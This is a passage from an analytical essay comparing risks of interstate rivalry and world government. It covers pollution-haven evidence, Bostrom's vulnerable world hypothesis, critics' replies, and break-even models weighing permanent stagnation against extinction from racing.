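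This evidence also concerns firms rather than states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so Congress could make both take the same precautions without a treaty or a world government. Courts can make firms pay for the damage they cause, and if a firm loses a race, it may go bankrupt, but its staff find other jobs. States have no such authority above them, and some fear conquest if they fall behind. The two kinds of rivalry are connected mainly through governments, which may be slow to restrain their own companies if they think foreign companies will overtake them.

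### Whether standards always fall

Economists have spent decades testing a similar fear about pollution, that governments might weaken their rules to keep factories from leaving. There is much better evidence that factories move to places with weaker rules than that governments weaken their own rules in response.

Some industries do move when regulation raises their costs. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, found that among 130 American industries between 1977 and 1986, net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in those whose pollution-control costs had risen most. Such moves can harm people in the country that receives the work. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*,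 found that babies born within two miles of Mexican recycling plants then became less healthy than those born slightly further away.

But governments have not generally responded by abandoning their rules. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) compared how strictly American states enforced federal pollution laws from 1985 to 2000. States followed the states they competed with for investment towards both stricter and weaker enforcement. Air pollution from American factories fell by about 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008, even though output grew. Shapiro and Walker (2018) attribute most of the fall to tighter regulation, not to dirty industries leaving.

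One reason is that controlling pollution is cheap for most manufacturers, usually around 1 per cent of sales or less. Few will move a factory to save that. In the racing model, this is the case where μ is large and carelessness gains very little. Voters also breathe the air near their own factories, so a government that relaxes its rules harms its own supporters.

Competition therefore does not always lead to a race to the bottom. Such races are most likely when precautions are burdensome, when a small lead is very valuable, and when outsiders bear much of the harm. Military technology often meets all three conditions. Advanced AI may too, but nobody has measured how much precautions slow its development.

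### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Racing to develop a dangerous technology makes it more dangerous, but some technologies might be disastrous even if nobody neglected safety. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

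Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

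He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | An atomic bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | Nuclear forces that an enemy could wipe out by striking first |
| 2b | Many people each do slight harm that adds up to a catastrophe | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
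| 0 | A discovery carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

The examples are imaginary, but each has some basis in history. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not.

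Bostrom asks what would have happened if the Manhattan Project's calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and if ruling it out would have taken ten more years. The danger would then have come from rivalry between states as much as from physics. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they feared that Hitler would not, so they might have tested the bomb anyway.

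Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. He thinks that halting technological development altogether is unrealistic, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. He has little hope of removing dangerous motives from the whole population. That leaves much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. States need stronger global governance to escape arms races and to limit damage that they do jointly. For a type 1 technology they would need both, and the exit option would be fatal, since one country with lax policing could be enough to let a single group kill millions.

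Bostrom claims that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim it is true. He regards the argument as one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance. Its strength, in his view, depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and other reasons might outweigh it.

### A defence of liberty and progress

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied that this remedy would probably increase the danger. He first argues that antidotes such as vaccines and better protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus without anyone watching every laboratory. If each dangerous invention has an antidote, faster research shortens the time between the invention and its antidote.

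Suppose an antidote takes ten years of research after a weapon appears, and the weapon has a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster each year until people are protected. The risk over the decade is 40 per cent. Doubling the research could cut the wait to five years and the risk to 23 per cent. But people also have to make and distribute the antidote. If that adds five years however fast the research goes, doubling the research cuts the risk only from 54 to 40 per cent. Defenders also have to protect everybody all the time against a weapon that an attacker may need to use only once. Faster research would also bring the next weapon sooner, and some weapons may have no antidote.

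Tabarrok is more convincing about governments. Most already have the power to end wasteful farm subsidies but seldom do, because farmers are the kind of organised lobby that Olson described. A world government could have the same weakness, so we cannot assume it would use its powers against the worst dangers. Tabarrok also expects it to do some harm deliberately. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to keep control, and would have reason to discourage even harmless inventions, because a static society is easier to rule.

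Badly aimed bans can also favour people who would misuse a technology. If the United Nations prohibited a cheaper way to enrich uranium, companies making reactor fuel would obey, but governments seeking bombs might not. Tabarrok therefore prefers to speed up protective technologies and leave most choices about research to individuals. He accepts that narrower international controls, like those on nuclear weapons, might reduce some large risks without the dangers of a world surveillance state.

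His argument supports free research better than rivalry between states. Scientists can be free even if the world's governments have agreed not to build a particular weapon, and scientists in competing states often work on weapons in secret. Antidotes also do little to reassure two nuclear powers that each fear the other will strike first.

### A future nobody chose

Competition could also lead to a world that almost nobody wanted, even without a catastrophe. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future". His historical model is the spread of farming, which nobody decided the world should adopt.

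He imagines a world run by digital minds that can copy and alter themselves. Those that worked hardest would multiply, and over many generations they might lose whatever did not help them compete. In an extreme version, which he takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious. In another scenario, settlers spread through space, and those who use resources only to expand further gradually outcompete the rest.

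Competition between states does not seem to have eliminated less competitive practices. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than coal, though nuclear power is safer and might make them more competitive, and these countries have survived. Assadi argues that the modern world changes too quickly for the most competitive practices to displace the rest. By the time one set of practices begins to win, new technology has made another set better. If technology stopped advancing, selection could continue until only the most competitive practices were left. A world of rival states might then be both stagnant and unable to choose anything else, so division does not fully protect against stagnation.

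Assadi names three things that might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a society could safely ignore its competitors. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong cooperation) × *P*(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. At one half each, this comes to 12.5 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, you would have to think each safeguard almost 80 per cent likely in its turn. The premise of inevitability is doubtful, however, because inventions and accidents might keep disturbing the competition before anything became permanent.

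Cooperation without a common ruler sometimes works. In the 1970s, fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They enforced the system themselves. States find this harder because they have more to hide. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify honestly that a country was dismantling nuclear weapons, but secretly helped it cheat. The winning program could accept objects containing very little nuclear material as real warheads.

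A future that nobody chose need not be bad. Nobody chose Europe's political fragmentation, and its defenders credit it with much of modern prosperity. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He also warns that rushing to create a world government to prevent such a future would raise the risk of global tyranny.

### When somebody wins the race

Rivalry between states can itself lead to a unified world if one of them wins. In his essay on singletons, Bostrom points out that an agency with a decisive lead in a technology such as AI could use it to stop others from catching up.

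Industrialisation raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, as Assadi notes. A similar leap by a country that already had 15 per cent might leave it with nearly all of the world's output. A reliable defence against nuclear missiles could give a country similar dominance if no other country had one. But several countries might advance together, and a leader might not use its advantage. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

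A world order imposed by the winner of a competition between states could be worse for innovation than one that states had negotiated. States that join a union by agreement can demand reserved powers, a court or a right to leave before they join. A winner doesn't need to bargain with anyone, and it may have won partly by taking risks that more careful competitors refused. Governments that reject every shared limit to preserve the exit option could therefore lose that option anyway if one of them wins.

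## Permanent stagnation compared with catastrophe from racing

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts both human extinction and permanent stagnation as existential catastrophes, which either end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently destroy most of its potential for a good future. On that view, a world government that prevented nuclear war but permanently froze technology would have exchanged one existential catastrophe for another. People who think a frozen but comfortable world would still be a good one can accept much more risk of stagnation in return for peace.

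### Why Bostrom counts stagnation as a catastrophe

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Kind of catastrophe | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it |
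| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches it in a way that is very bad and cannot be put right |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them |

Stagnation may follow a collapse from which people never recover, or a repeating cycle of collapse and recovery. Progress may also simply level off, which is how a peaceful world state would be most likely to stagnate. Bostrom's category is wide enough to include a society that advanced for another five thousand years and then stopped short of technological maturity.

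He ranks a plateau with extinction because of how much future life humanity would miss. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> more human lives, or 10<sup>18</sup> years of life at a hundred years each. If people settle the parts of the universe within reach, he estimates at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life, which is 10<sup>16</sup> times as much. By this measure, humanity would lose almost as much by stagnating on Earth as by going extinct.

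Many people will find this conclusion absurd. A world that stopped inventing tomorrow could still have friendship, music, children and decent hospitals for millions of years, while an empty planet would have none of them. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2022), a critic of this school of thought, objects that the "potential" in such definitions typically means colonising space, creating a superior posthuman species and simulating huge numbers of digital people. Someone who does not want those things loses much less from stagnation. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp go further in *Democratising Risk*, writing that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find even a future without industry abhorrent, because "it all depends on one's notion of potential".

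The example of a future without industry weakens their objection, since nearly half of all children in preindustrial societies died before growing up. The objection is much stronger for a world that stagnated at today's level, which would keep its vaccines and clean water. Bostrom's answer to the objection in that case depends on how much weight future people deserve.

### Extinction, stagnation and people not yet born

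In *What We Owe The Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he estimated that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about a thousand future people will live for every person alive today. If it lasts much longer, the number could be millions or more.

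Suppose the value of the future is the sum of the good in all future lives. Extinction is then far worse than stagnation if humanity would have stayed on Earth anyway, because a stagnant Earth could hold about as many people as a progressing one. The two are nearly equally bad only if progress would have led people to settle other star systems. A longtermist who doubts that space settlement will ever be practical should reject Bostrom's ranking.

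Others think that nobody loses anything by never being born. MacAskill finds this view intuitive but wrong. He argues that creating a person who would suffer terribly throughout life is clearly bad, so creating someone whose every day was as good as your best should be good. Many philosophers accept the first judgment but deny that the second follows. If they are right, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. Stagnation kills nobody directly, although it could deny people now alive the cures on which Bostrom based his 97 per cent threshold for launching superintelligence.

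Even someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to care what happens after those people die, because some of their projects depend on it. In the same interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, said that scientific research and long-lasting buildings would seem much less worthwhile if humanity were going to disappear in 2040 or 2070. Extinction would undermine nearly all such projects. Under permanent stagnation, a novelist could still hope for readers in 2300, but a scientist could not hope that somebody would build on her work.

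### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that rivalry between states carries a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, that a unified world carries 0.05 per cent, and that unification also brings permanent stagnation with probability *s*. The 0.2 per cent figure is probably high for rivalry alone, because it comes to about 18 per cent a century, close to the one in six that Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) for all existential risks over the next hundred years.

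Suppose also that the danger lasts for *T* years, after which any survivors are safe. Humanity survives rivalry with probability *e*<sup>−0.002*T*</sup> and survives under unity with probability *e*<sup>−0.0005*T*</sup>. If a stagnant world is worth nothing, unity is better when

(1 − *s*)·*e*<sup>−0.0005*T*</sup> > *e*<sup>−0.002*T*</sup>

which simplifies to

*s* < 1 − *e*<sup>−0.0015*T*</sup>

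The break-even value of *s* is about 7 per cent if the danger lasts 50 years and 26 per cent if it lasts 200. Unity removes more extinction risk when the danger lasts longer, which can justify accepting a higher risk of stagnation.

Three changes make the calculation more realistic. Let *v* be the value of a stagnant world as a share of the value of one that keeps progressing, and let *q* be the chance that the stagnation eventually ends and humanity regains everything it would have had. Unity is then better when

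*s*(1 − *v*)(1 − *q*) < 1 − *e*<sup>−0.0015*T*</sup>

One state might also win the race and take over the rest, which would unify the world. If this happens with probability *w*, and the winner's world order is as likely to stagnate as a negotiated one, rivalry carries some of the same risk of stagnation. The right-hand side of the condition must then be divided by 1 − *w*·*e*<sup>−0.0015*T*</sup>, which makes it larger.

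| Assumptions | Break-even *s* over 50 years | Break-even *s* over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation is worthless and never ends | 7% | 26% |
| A stagnant world is worth half as much (*v* = 0.5) | 14% | 52% |
| A stagnant world is worth 90% as much (*v* = 0.9) | 72% | Unity always better |
| Even chance of recovery (*q* = 0.5) | 14% | 52% |
| Worth half as much, with an even chance of recovery | 29% | Unity always better |
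| Worthless, but a 25% chance that the race ends in unity | 9% | 32% |
| Worthless, but a 50% chance that the race ends in unity | 13% | 41% |

"Always better" means unity would be the better choice even if it were certain to cause stagnation. The result depends most on *v*, the value of a stagnant world. Raising *v* from zero to 90 per cent multiplies the acceptable risk of stagnation by ten.

The last two rows may favor rivalry too much, because a winner who bargained with nobody could well run a worse world than a negotiated union would. Suppose the race has a 50% chance of producing a winner, and the winner's order is twice as likely to stagnate as a negotiated union. Both paths then carry the same risk of stagnation, and unity is better for any value of *s* because its risk of extinction is lower.

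### The inputs nobody can measure

The result depends on how much unification would reduce the yearly risk of extinction. There are no data on this because humanity has never gone extinct, and the decades without a nuclear war are consistent with very different estimates of the danger. If unification removed only a tenth as much risk, 0.015 percentage points a year, the break-even value over 50 years would fall from 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If rivalry carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, the break-even value would rise to 38 per cent.

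The evidence for *s* and *q* is no better. No world state has ever existed, and outsiders ended or relieved the best-known historical stagnations. Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent for a world tyranny lasting a thousand years is a personal guess about a different outcome. The chance that a race produces a single winner is slightly easier to judge, because people can observe how far ahead the leaders are. *v* is largely a moral judgment, so two people who agreed on every fact could still choose different values for it.

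We can therefore use the calculation to check whether someone's views are consistent, but not to decide which world to prefer. Someone who accepts the two extinction risks, expects the danger to last 50 years and considers permanent stagnation as bad as extinction should support unification only if they think its chance of causing stagnation is below 7 per cent.

### The danger of standing still

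A stagnant world may be unsafe, which would make *v* lower than that world's comforts suggest. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes. Climbing is dangerous, but a climber who stays in one spot will eventually tire and fall. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning coal and oil, with no good substitute, until they severely damaged the climate or ran out of fuel. If it stopped today, the world would keep its nuclear weapons and its methods for engineering viruses, but nobody would invent better defences against them.

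MacAskill also expects falling birth rates to slow technological progress, since fewer people will be available to do research. That could happen in a world of rival states too, so *s* should strictly be only the extra chance of stagnation that unification brings. He thinks a variety of societies would make recovery more likely, because growth would have to restart in only one of them.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) presents an economic model of this problem. It starts with "state risk", the danger of living at a given level of technology. Humanity, like a world state, can last forever only if its yearly risk falls fast enough that the total over all future time is finite. If technology freezes at a dangerous level, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. Life might be safer at first,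 but people would have to go through dirty industrialisation and the nuclear standoffs again, and if the period were repeated enough times, one repetition would presumably end in disaster.

Faster growth reduces total risk in this model because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. If a stage of technology carries a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total risk from about 4.9 to 2.5 per cent. This helps only if a safer stage lies ahead, because otherwise catastrophe comes eventually at any speed.

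Wealth gives a reason to expect a safer stage. Let *A* be the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and let *x* be the share of that amount they actually consume, with the rest given up for safety. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄·*A*<sup>α</sup>·*x*<sup>β</sup>

where δ̄ is a constant and β is greater than α. In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption at the old level and spend the whole gain on safety, *x* halves and the risk falls by half.

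Poor societies have good reasons to choose consumption over safety. As people grow richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they become willing to pay more for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises for a time and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for inequality. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that higher yearly risks along the way may be worth accepting, because a society that sooner becomes rich enough to prioritise safety has fewer dangerous years overall.

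In their simulation, the yearly risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent today and begins to fall in about 25 years. Civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever, and suddenly gaining ten years of technological progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The disadvantage of freezing technology also takes a long time to appear. With the same parameters, a world that froze today would keep its risk near 0.1 per cent, while the growing world's risk would first rise to nearly twice that. For roughly the next 270 years, the frozen world would be more likely to have survived. By then both would have about a 75 per cent chance of survival. After that the growing world would be ahead, and the frozen world's chance would keep falling towards zero. The model therefore gives a strong argument against permanent stagnation but very little reason to fear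 a twenty-year halt.

### Conditions under which faster growth does not reduce risk

Long-term survival in this model requires a strong wealth effect. Economists describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a number γ, and survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. Below that, extra consumption remains so attractive that the yearly risk settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a conventional estimate, but economists infer γ from how people respond to ordinary changes in income and risk, not from decisions about human extinction.

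The source of the danger also matters. "Transition risk" comes from inventing something new, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn, rather than from living with existing technology. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, running the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping permanently avoids the risk from all later ones. If experiments are more dangerous when several happen together, faster growth increases the total risk unless safety policy compensates. It might, because a programme that tests wastewater for new viruses protects against ten risky experiments as well as it protects against one. But some precautions can't be shared in this way, because each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

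Ord's figures suggest that most of the danger lies ahead. He put the existential risk over the next century at about one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change, but one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI. On those numbers, a world that had stopped before developing the most dangerous biotechnology and AI could have lasted a very long time. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, includes a similar objection, that if people are still low on a "risk mountain" with a very high peak, staying there might be better than climbing over it. The argument for stopping is weaker once the dangerous technology exists, since people would have to live with it indefinitely.

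In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), that this rate stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. 2PM concludes from this that civilisation should speed up and that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". The 2024 version of the paper supports a much weaker conclusion. In it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state explicitly that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that strict regulation arrives sooner.

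It also assumes that every technology speeds up together. If dangerous inventions accelerate while methods of controlling them improve at their old pace, the total risk can become infinite, which reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. A policy that speeds up vaccine development and slows research on making viruses deadlier could do more good than any change in the overall rate of growth.

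For a divided world, the model's most important assumption is that someone chooses the best policy for everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling as societies grow richer. A country with a tenth of the world's people bears the full burden of its own precautions, but nine-tenths of the people they protect live elsewhere, so it will tend to take too few. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early version of the model, added that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich the competitors become. For example, the United States built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when it was the richest country in history.

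The growth model therefore doesn't favour either side. It implies that a world government that stagnated permanently would eventually fail to protect its people. But rival states have trouble agreeing on the policy that makes growth safe, and a unified world that kept innovating could adopt it more easily.

### Which mistakes can be reversed

If a race ends in extinction, nobody is left to correct the mistake. After a halt in progress, people can still change their minds and resume it, unless some power stops them. This seems to favour a temporary limit over both open racing and a permanent union. The world could slow down at a dangerous point, learn more, and then decide whether to go on.

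The break-even formula shows that this option also needs safeguards. Suppose a ten-year limit lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent while it lasts. If permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, the limit is worth having only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 1.5 per cent. A short limit prevents less extinction than a long union does, so it justifies a smaller risk of stagnation. It might prevent even less, because some of the danger could return when the limit ended.

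Temporary limits do better when the danger is concentrated in one step. Suppose developing a technology now carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and ten years of safety research would reduce it to 10 per cent. The delay is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below 11 per cent, since 0.9 × (1 − 0.11) is about 0.8. Temporary limits should therefore target only the few technologies where waiting would greatly reduce the risk.

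Opponents reply that governments rarely give back powers they take in an emergency. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew during wars and depressions and then shrank only partway back. Syria declared a state of emergency in 1963 and kept it until 2011. An international limit would also create groups with an interest in keeping it, as the whaling and drug bans did.

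Some emergency powers do end. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 because of the war and kept them for years after it. In 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges criticised the police for routinely demanding cards. Voters then replaced the party in power, and the new government abolished the cards in 1952. Syria's emergency law, which lasted four times as long, gave its rulers the means to stop citizens from refusing publicly, judges from criticising the government, and voters from replacing it.

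How a limit affects its potential opponents therefore matters at least as much as how long it is officially meant to last. Inspections that count chips in large data centres leave critics free to publish, campaign and vote. But if officials decide which ideas researchers may discuss, critics may be unable to produce the evidence for ending the limit. The advantage of a halt over extinction is that people can still reverse it, and automated enforcement that no later government could switch off would remove that advantage.
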